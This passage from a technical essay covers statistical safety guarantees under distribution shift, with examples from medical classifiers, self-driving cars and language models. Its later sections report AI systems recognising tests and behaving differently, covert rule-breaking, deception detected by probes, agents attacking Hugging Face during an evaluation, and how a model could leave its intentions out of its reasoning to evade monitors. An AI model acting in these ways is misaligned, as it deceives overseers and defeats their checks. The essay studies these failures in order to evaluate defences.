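Because adaptation uses only unlabelled images, the two-worlds argument still rules out a bound on the error at B. Adaptation also changes the network, so the 6.2% limit at A no longer applies. A's staff could test the adapted network on fresh labelled images from A, but this would show only whether it had become worse on familiar images.

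### SODA-MPC

SODA-MPC combines an ensemble, a calibrated alarm and a fallback in one system. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, designed it for a self-driving vehicle approaching a pedestrian. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a route over the next few seconds, follows the start of the plan and then plans again. Every 0.2 seconds, the controller takes these steps:

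1. Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions.
2. The controller calculates the covariance of the ten predictions. Its largest eigenvalue, the variance in the direction of greatest disagreement, is the alarm score.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, the controller plans a route around the path that the networks predict on average.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the controller ignores the predictions. It plans to avoid the reachable set, which contains every place that the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second.

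Contreras and colleagues set the threshold at the 97th lowest of 100 calibration scores, which gives a false-alarm probability of 4/101, or about 4%. They took one calibration point from each of 100 pedestrian paths because positions on the same path are related. The true false-alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

This calibration guarantee covers only false alarms, as Contreras and colleagues acknowledge. The fallback has a separate, physics-based guarantee that the vehicle will avoid the pedestrian if it can find and follow a route outside the reachable set and the pedestrian stays within the assumed maximum speed. The vehicle must also measure positions accurately and respond to the controls as its model predicts. Neither guarantee covers the time between a change in the pedestrian's behaviour and the alarm.

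#### Results in simulation

Contreras and colleagues tested SODA-MPC in 20 simulations, each with one pedestrian. In ten, the pedestrian followed a recorded path across the road. In the other ten, the pedestrian followed such a path for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the vehicle to force a collision. SODA-MPC had no collisions. It raised false alarms in 12 of 270 checks on ordinary behaviour (4.4%) and detected the attack in 210 of 230 checks on attacks (91.3%).

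The detection delay is more informative than the 91.3% detection rate. In every attack the detector missed the first two checks after the change and caught all the later ones, so a longer simulation would have produced a higher rate. The alarm came about 0.6 seconds after the pedestrian turned. At its initial speed of 10 metres per second, the vehicle would travel about 6 metres in that time.

In tests, SODA-MPC, which switches between an ensemble's predictions and reachable sets, got past ordinary pedestrians in 60% of runs and avoided collisions with attacking ones. A controller that always used the ensemble got past ordinary pedestrians in 70% of runs but collided with attacking ones. A controller that always used reachable sets avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its goal.

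Ten attacks without a collision are weak evidence of a low collision rate. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on that rate would still be 26%, because a system that collides in 26% of attacks would avoid a collision in all ten about 5% of the time. The ten attacks also all involved the same type of behaviour. A pedestrian who misled all ten networks in the same way would raise no alarm, and the vehicle would continue to plan around the wrong path.

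The team also tested the alarm on Trajectron++, a much larger prediction model, using recorded traffic. The alarm flagged 91.7% of 230 altered paths and 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary ones. The false-alarm rate exceeded 4% because an alarm at any moment flagged the whole path, while the calibration covered only a single moment chosen at random. Calibrating on the highest score from each path would limit false alarms for whole paths. This experiment tested only the alarm, because the recorded vehicles could not react to it.

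#### Simulators as a source of answers

Dutta and colleagues use disagreement between the networks in an ensemble before deployment. The networks predict how well a controller will perform from different starting conditions. Dutta's team simulates the conditions on which the networks disagree most, adds the results to the training data and repeats the process. The team then calculates a lower bound on the controller's performance that holds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, or 95% for λ = 20. The bound covers a family of distributions in which a fixed share of cases can come from anywhere in the chosen set of starting conditions.

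The vehicle simulator supplies correct answers, though it helps only as far as it matches the real road. B's staff lack such answers because they can't use a simulator to get the diagnosis for any image they choose.

### When a safe fallback exists

An alarm prevents harm only if something better than the network's answer is available in time. The fallback must not rely on the prediction that triggered the alarm. SODA-MPC's reachable sets meet this requirement because they are based on a maximum pedestrian speed instead of the networks' predictions. But they grow quickly. At that speed, a pedestrian could run 9 metres in any direction in two seconds, and the simulated road was only 7.2 metres wide. In a crowd, every route may cross a reachable set, and Contreras and colleagues say their fallback may be too cautious there.

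Stopping is often the simplest fallback for a slow vehicle, but it can be dangerous on a motorway and is impossible for an aeroplane in flight. A weather service could switch from a neural network's forecast to a physics-based model's when record-breaking weather seems likely. That may be an improvement, but physics-based models also miss many records, so a fallback can be better than the network and still be unsafe.

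At hospital B, the dermatologist is a good fallback only if the referrals arrive in time and the dermatologist can diagnose images from the new scanner. If the detector catches 90% of that scanner's images, the classifier gives wrong answers on at most 5.8% of all hospital B's images. If the dermatologist misdiagnoses 10% of the referred images, that adds 2.2 percentage points, for a total error rate of at most 8%.

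The dermatologist's capacity also limits how much a detector can help. A detector that flags 22% of images sends the dermatologist 220 out of every 1,000. If the dermatologist can read only 100 of them in time, the other 120 patients must wait or accept the classifier's answer. Raising the alarm threshold would shorten the queue, but it could leave most of the new scanner's images to the classifier.

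## Which of these guarantees carry over to language models and agents?

The rank argument and the two-worlds argument treat the network as a black box, so they apply equally to language models and image classifiers. But the conditions for a guarantee are harder to meet for language models.

Developers train language models on text from so many sources that they usually can't say whether a request lies outside the training distribution. Conformal guarantees don't require them to, but they do require the requests in use to be exchangeable with those used for calibration. A user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question until the answer changes, so later requests can depend on earlier outputs. A request for a biography also has far too many possible answers to list in a prediction set, whereas a lesion classifier has only two.

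Agents add another difficulty. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending an email, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. One wrong command can put the agent in a situation that none of its test runs reached, even if nothing else has changed.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid listing possible answers. Instead of enlarging a set, they make the model's answer less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true whichever town in Kentucky he came from, so the sentence stands for a whole set of more detailed answers. An answer that makes fewer claims stands for a larger set, and it is correct exactly when the truth lies in that set. The method works as follows:

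1. Split the model's answer to each of n calibration questions into separate claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it reappears in five fresh answers to the same question.
3. For each question, find the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
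4. Choose one of these n thresholds by the same rank rule as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new question, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose hospital A uses a language model to answer patients' questions. One calibration answer contains true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and a false claim with a score of 0.6. Removing the false claim requires a threshold just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim that scored 0.3. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the staff use the 90th smallest threshold. By the rank argument, there is at least a 90% chance that a new answer needs a threshold no higher than this, in which case every remaining claim is true.

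Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. Before filtering, about a quarter of its biographies contained no false claims. Removing about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share from roughly 75% to roughly 90%. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the claims had a similar effect. Average correctness closely matched the target, but correctness varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 9 points, because each set contained only 25 questions.

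The guarantee depends on what the annotators accept as true, and Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct. It also assumes that the merging step, which GPT-4 performed, neither adds nor drops a claim. Omissions do not count as errors. If the filter keeps a drug's dose but deletes the warning about its side effects, the answer may be dangerous even if every remaining claim is true.

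An empty answer also counts as correct. If 90 of 100 filtered answers are correct but 40 of those are empty, only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers (83%) are correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that empty answers made the method much less useful at high targets. The models had reference texts containing the information needed to answer, so an empty answer was a failure.

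### Factuality after a change of model

Chen and colleagues also tested the guarantee under shift. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer questions, and set the threshold using either claims from the same model or Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 annotated examples from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, correctness could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scoring methods stayed above the target, but they removed many more true claims and did not consistently stay above it with other models. Replacing a language model with a newer version is therefore a distribution shift, even if users keep asking the same questions.

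In another experiment, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Correctness fell sharply as the proportion of false claims rose. The test was severe because they kept only false claims that a language model judged it might have produced itself.

Adding false claims to the calibration data helped only if there were enough of them. With 25% in the test answers and 10% in the calibration answers, correctness stayed far below the target. With 25% in both, correctness came close to the target, but many more answers were empty. A developer who doesn't know how common such claims will be once the model is in use has the same problem as hospital B's staff choosing a radius for a robust prediction set.

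### Reweighting prompts

Under covariate shift, weights based on density ratios can correct the calibration data. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to estimate these ratios directly from prompts because there are too many possible word sequences.

The first experiment tested ordinary conformal prediction without a correction. Sixteen open models answered multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, with six options per question. Calibrating on one subject and testing on another gave 272 combinations. Every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some combinations, and several models fell short on more than half.

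Their remedy converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and estimates the density ratios from those numbers. It also replaces the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. Median coverage rose for all sixteen models, with the largest gains where the ordinary method had failed worst, and the prediction sets grew only modestly.

Replacing a new prompt's own weight removes a safeguard. With that weight, a prompt unlike any calibration prompt would get a set containing every answer. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, it gets the same threshold as every other prompt, which can hide the mismatch, as the capped density ratio did for the new scanner's images. The sets do get larger when few calibration prompts are relevant. With a 90% target, every set contains all the answers if the effective sample size is below nine.

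Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a total variation term, which nobody can calculate without correct answers from the new subject. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of bound from missed answers to any bounded loss that never increases as the prediction sets grow.

Requests can also change gradually. *CoFact* re-estimates the density ratios as requests arrive and gives an upper bound on the gap between the actual and intended rates of false answers. *Beyond Reactivity* instead adapts the requested miss rate over time, using a changing step size. *CoFact* is designed for covariate shift, where the requests change but the correct answer to each one stays the same. An election can violate this assumption by changing the correct answer to a question about who currently leads a country.

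### From school mathematics to graduate science

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi et al., 2026) uses conformal prediction while training a language model. In the training method it modifies, the model answers each question many times and learns from which attempts were correct. C-GRPO saves computation by stopping after 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts if the prediction set has shrunk to a single answer. Otherwise, it continues to 32.

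Fayyazi and colleagues calibrated the sets on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, with a coverage target of 88%, and tested them on other collections. They calculated a lower bound on coverage by subtracting two amounts from the target, an estimated total variation distance and half a percentage point to account for the size of the calibration set.

| Test questions | Estimated distance | Lower bound | Measured coverage |
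|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage was above the calculated bound in every case, but on the science questions the sets missed the correct answer about two and a half times as often as intended. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, slightly fewer than the 200 to 400 test questions the paper reports for each collection, so the last row deserves some caution.

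The lower bounds in the table are not guarantees, because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distance from a few features of the questions: how often the model solved them, how much its answers varied in length, and how many words they shared with the calibration questions. The distance measured on these features can't exceed the distance between the full distributions, and it may be much smaller. A reader can usually tell a school arithmetic problem from a graduate chemistry question, so the full distance is probably close to 1 and the real lower bound close to 0%.

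One of the features, the solve rate, also requires correct answers to the new questions. Anyone who has those answers can measure coverage directly.

Even without shift, the guarantee for stopping early is weaker than 88% coverage suggests. At each fixed number of attempts, the method stops at a wrong answer on at most 12% of all questions. If it stopped on 40% of questions, up to 30% of those stops could be wrong. The 12% limit also applies separately to each of the five permitted numbers of attempts, so the whole procedure is guaranteed only to stop at a wrong answer on no more than 60% of questions. Fayyazi and colleagues prove a stricter version that divides the 12% among the five, but they did not use it in their experiments.

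### What clean test runs can establish

Developers can avoid prediction sets altogether and simply count failures in test runs. Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. To limit the expected number to one, the developer would need about 30 million runs without a failure.

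The runs must also be independent. If the developer ran each of 300 tasks ten times and the agent always did the same thing on a given task, the 3,000 runs would contain only 300 independent results, and the limit would be 1%.

The calculation applies only if future use resembles the test. If 1% of real tasks are of a kind the test never included, the agent could fail on all of them. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or 110,000 failures in ten million uses, and a million more runs of the original test would hardly lower it. In the CoinRun experiments on goal misgeneralisation, the coin was always at the end of the training levels, so an agent that ignored the coin could have completed any number of such levels without failing.

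For agents, it also matters whether the test counts steps or whole runs. If an agent fails on 0.1% of its steps and these failures are independent, it fails at least once in 9.5% of 100-step runs. Counting whole runs estimates this rate directly, without assuming anything about how the steps within a run depend on one another.

Whole runs can also serve as calibration examples for an alarm. Suppose a detector scores every step and the agent stops at the first alarm. The developer records the highest score in each of 99 harmless runs and uses the 95th lowest of these as the threshold. The alarm then stops at most 5% of new harmless runs from the same distribution. This bound holds even though the agent influences its own inputs, because the agent behaves exactly as it did in calibration until the alarm sounds. If the agent instead responded to an alarm by taking a different action and continuing,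 it could reach situations that no calibration run contained.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each prompt, the probability that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a clean test, which treats each prompt only as a pass or a failure. The probability can be far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few responses. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, multiplying the model's probabilities for its successive tokens gives the probability without any sampling.

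They then study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. For a prompt with probability p, let u = −ln p, so that a smaller u means a likelier failure. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, suggests that among the most dangerous prompts

share of prompts with −ln p ≤ u ≈ C uᵇ,

where C and b are constants to fit to the test results. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which the developer can extend beyond the tested prompts.

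Suppose that the worst 1 in 100 prompts have a u of at most 24 and the worst 1 in 1,000 have a u of at most 12. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then halves u:

| Number of prompts | Typical u of the worst prompt | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 22% |

Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 tested prompts would almost certainly reveal no failures, but the worst of a million prompts would produce a failure about one time in five.

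Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several unwanted behaviours for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts are estimates, not bounds, because the line may not stay straight beyond the data. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If users look for prompts that trigger the behaviour, the worst ones can be much worse than forecast.

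### When a model recognises a test

Test prompts may differ from real ones in ways that a language model can detect. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 records from 61 datasets as tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline.

These scores also say something about the size of the shift. If the total variation distance between two distributions is d, no method of telling them apart can have an AUROC above

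1 − (1 − d)²/2.

An AUROC of 0.83 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.42, apart from sampling error, and 0.92 implies at least 0.6. At a distance of 0.42, a failure rate of 0.1% in the tests is compatible with a rate above 40% in use. This is a worst case, because a model may recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to break rules covertly. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert rule-breaking for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often referred to being tested. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more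 common when they reduced it, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that the tests it doesn't recognise resemble real use. If it recognised 13% of 3,000 runs without a failure, the other 2,610 would still put an upper bound of 0.11% on the failure rate. If it recognised 90%, only 300 runs would be informative and the bound would be 1%. A model probably recognises more tests than it mentions, because it can recognise one without saying so.

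### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Developers can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate while it processes text. A probe is a small, often linear, classifier trained to use these numbers to detect, for example, deception or a harmful request. Probes add little computation, but they, like any other classifier, can fail on new data.

Some probes have worked well on data that differs from their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest text and tested them on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*,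 McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations that also worked well on real ones.

Other probes have learned shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful requests did poorly on new data because they relied on trigger words and phrasing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probes for cyber misuse did poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New probe designs handled the longer inputs, but reliable performance across several kinds of shift also required more varied training data.

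Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider their probes too weak to be a robust defence. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. If 1,000 of ten million responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would find 950 and also flag about 100,000 honest ones. That estimate holds only if the honest responses resemble the conversations used to set the threshold. If longer conversations raised the false-alarm rate to 3%, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 responses.

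## Should a safety claim rest on a bound or on mitigations?

Neither clean test runs nor monitors such as probes establish how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations. Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence a safety claim should rest on, especially for AI systems that could do serious damage.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to give a quantitative guarantee. Their proposal has three components:

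1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The fallback in SODA-MPC, the vehicle controller described earlier, works similarly on a small scale. Its world model is the pedestrian's assumed top speed, its specification forbids collisions, and it accepts only routes that avoid every place the pedestrian could reach. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way, with a world model that allows a set of behaviours and a verifier that checks all of them. The drawback is excessive caution, as with SODA-MPC's fallback.

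Their case against relying on tests alone resembles the two-worlds argument. Every test-based claim assumes that the test inputs are similar enough to those in use. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for powerful AI in particular, because using it will create situations without precedent and because a deceptive system could recognise a test. They also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. (This supports theory in general more than formal proof, since bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.)

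A guarantee of this kind also has to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Someone still has to supply ε, which is as hard to justify as the radius of a ball of distributions.

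Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 0, the assumptions are only implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Writing the specification can be equally hard. "Misses at most 5% of melanomas" is precise, but specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice.

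### Who checks the world model?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather put that effort into threat modelling, or working out directly how a system could cause harm. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, says that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He advises extreme scepticism about claims that it will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques its author knew of.

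Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. This works for uncertainty that someone has thought to include, but a model built at hospital A might not allow for a scanner that nobody there had seen.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. That may be true, but the argument doesn't cover systems that can do harm without planning, such as a classifier that misses melanomas. Even if a powerful AI could predict the world, people might not be able to write down and audit a model that did the same.

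Their last reply is the most convincing. Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Threat modelling, for example, assumes that the list of threats is complete. The remaining disagreement is about whether a formal proof adds enough to justify the effort.

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete sets of symbolic rules. A commenter on his post replied that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, and that physicists already have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells. At hospital B, optics might describe how the new scanner alters colours, and a verifier might then prove that the alteration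 never changes the classifier's answer, but it could not prove that the answer was right.

### Layers that fail on the same input

The main alternative to a guarantee is defence in depth, which combines several mitigations so that one can stop what another misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, which isolates a model from outside systems. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. As more people gain access to the model, its alignment and system-level controls become more important.

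It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of such layers. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, each layer misses 100. If no action is in both groups of 100, the layers jointly miss nothing. If the groups are identical, they jointly miss 100, or 10%. The product, 1%, is correct only if the misses are independent. In general, for two layers with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

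joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p).

A correlation of just 0.2 raises the joint rate from 1% to 2.8%.

Distribution shift can produce this correlation. Suppose 5% of harmful actions are of an unfamiliar kind that every layer misses, and each layer independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall.

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if all misses are independent | Joint miss rate with the unfamiliar 5% |
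|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

Adding more layers of this kind cannot bring the rate below 5%. Tests on familiar actions would not reveal the problem, because in them each layer would miss 5.3% and the pair would miss 0.28%, as expected if the layers were independent.

Dalrymple and colleagues correctly note that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, their combined failure rate is at most 1/n² if the failures are independent. Their examples are a vehicle with several types of sensor and an ensemble of models that looks for malicious inputs. Independence is more plausible for the sensors than for an ensemble of similar networks, since radar may still work in fog that blocks a camera's view.

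OpenAI's layers could share a weakness too. OpenAI says its monitors work better when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. A model that recognised tests and left such intentions out of its reasoning could both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitor. A sandbox doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it adds a different kind of protection.

If the dependence between layers is unknown, the stack's miss rate can only be guaranteed to be no higher than that of its best layer. A valid bound on one layer therefore also bounds the whole stack, provided that the other layers don't interfere with it. Developers can also test the whole stack. If it stopped all 300 independent harmful actions in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 1%, however the layers are related. That limit would apply only to actions like those tested. OpenAI has its strongest models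 try to escape their isolation, which is a harder test than a random sample, though a later model might find a route that they missed.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines bounds, tests and mitigations in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

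OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists some of the recommended measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, and should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that can block a run. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and use a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. These measures are mitigations and tests rather than bounds, and the guidelines cover training but not deployment.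 By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

One objection is that a safety case for AI cannot be as rigorous as one for an aircraft. OpenAI concedes that such rigor is difficult, because each new level of capability adds complexity, and it treats the guidelines as a first version. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the guidelines would be enough, but he thinks fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of where they are today.

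A safety case can also look thorough but rest on a weak premise, and the developer who writes it usually wants to proceed. Putting the argument in writing helps reviewers see which premises to challenge, but that helps only if they are willing and able to stop the project. OpenAI says that its own Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

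A small safety case for hospital B might claim that at most 7% of all diagnoses are wrong, using three premises:

| Premise | Evidence | The premise fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier errs on at most 6.2% of A-like images | A's 10,000 test images | B's pathologists use a different criterion |
| Every new-scanner image goes to a dermatologist instead | The scanner type recorded with each image | Some records are wrong or missing |
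| The dermatologist errs on at most 10% of those images | A random sample with biopsy results | A less experienced doctor takes over |

The 7% comes from 0.8 × 6.2% + 0.2 × 10%. If the two numerical limits each hold with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. The calculation needs the mitigation in the second row, because without it the new scanner's images would go to a classifier whose error on them has no established limit.

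### Bounds with doubtful assumptions

A bound that depends on a doubtful assumption could mislead people more than a figure presented as an estimate, because they may remember the bound and forget the assumption. The lower bounds on coverage in the C-GRPO experiments carry this risk, because they depend on an estimated distance that was probably far too small.

Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments suggest that estimates can mislead more often than bounds. Thresholded confidence understated the error far more often than their disagreement bound did, even for networks trained on similar features, where the bound's assumption is least credible. The comparison is somewhat unfair to estimates, because even an unbiased one is too low about half the time. The bound was also looser, so a hospital relying on it might reject a classifier that is good enough.

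It also matters whether readers can judge the assumption. If B's engineers say that the error is at most 10% provided that the classifier errs on at most 30% of the new scanner's images, a dermatologist can dispute the 30%. If they estimate a 9% error from the network's confidence, they rely just as much on an assumption, that confidence still tracks accuracy on the new scanner, but a reader who sees only "about 9%" has no reason to question it. But a bound is more misleading than an estimate when its assumption is missing from the report or too technical for the people who must decide.

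### Legal duties and operating domains

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but doesn't require a proof or set a numerical limit on errors. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so the instructions that hospital B receives could give a figure measured at hospital A.

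*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The later date would probably apply to a lesion classifier sold as a medical device.

Engineering guidance for vehicles instead restricts the conditions in which a system may operate. SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation, uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency likewise asks developers to define a domain for a machine-learning component and to monitor whether its inputs stay inside it.

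A declared domain reduces the situations that a safety claim has to cover. Hospital A could declare its classifier unsuitable for any scanner absent from its test data, and Hospital B would then have to send the new scanner's images elsewhere. This works if someone records the change, but enforcing the restriction for unrecorded changes depends on a detector, whose miss rate is again unknown.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

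Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving vehicle covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle with exactly that rate would complete the million miles without a failure 37% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

Deaths are so rare that they require far more driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula then gives

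ln 20 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until they had been involved in about 96 deaths, which at the same rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

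By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. RAND's calculation requires miles without a single death, and this figure can't show that because it combines deaths with serious injuries.

Combining the two allows a useful comparison much sooner. In Waymo's data through March 2026, the human benchmark for such crashes is 0.23 per million miles, about 21 times the death rate that RAND used. The data imply about 3 crashes, compared with 50 expected at the benchmark rate. At 95% confidence, a count of 3 is consistent with a true average as high as 8.8, so the reduction would be at least 82% if the benchmark were exact.

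Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that operators must file with the federal safety regulator. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. RAND's argument about timing still holds. Waymo gathered this evidence on public roads after removing the human driver, so any earlier safety claim had to rest on other grounds.

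The results also apply to a limited domain. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmarks leave out motorways. Within that domain, performance carried over fairly well between cities. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury ranged from 0.57 to 0.93 per million miles across five cities, while the human benchmark ranged from 2.03 to 7.25. None of the five cities gets much snow, but in July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless operations in Denver, where it snows every winter.
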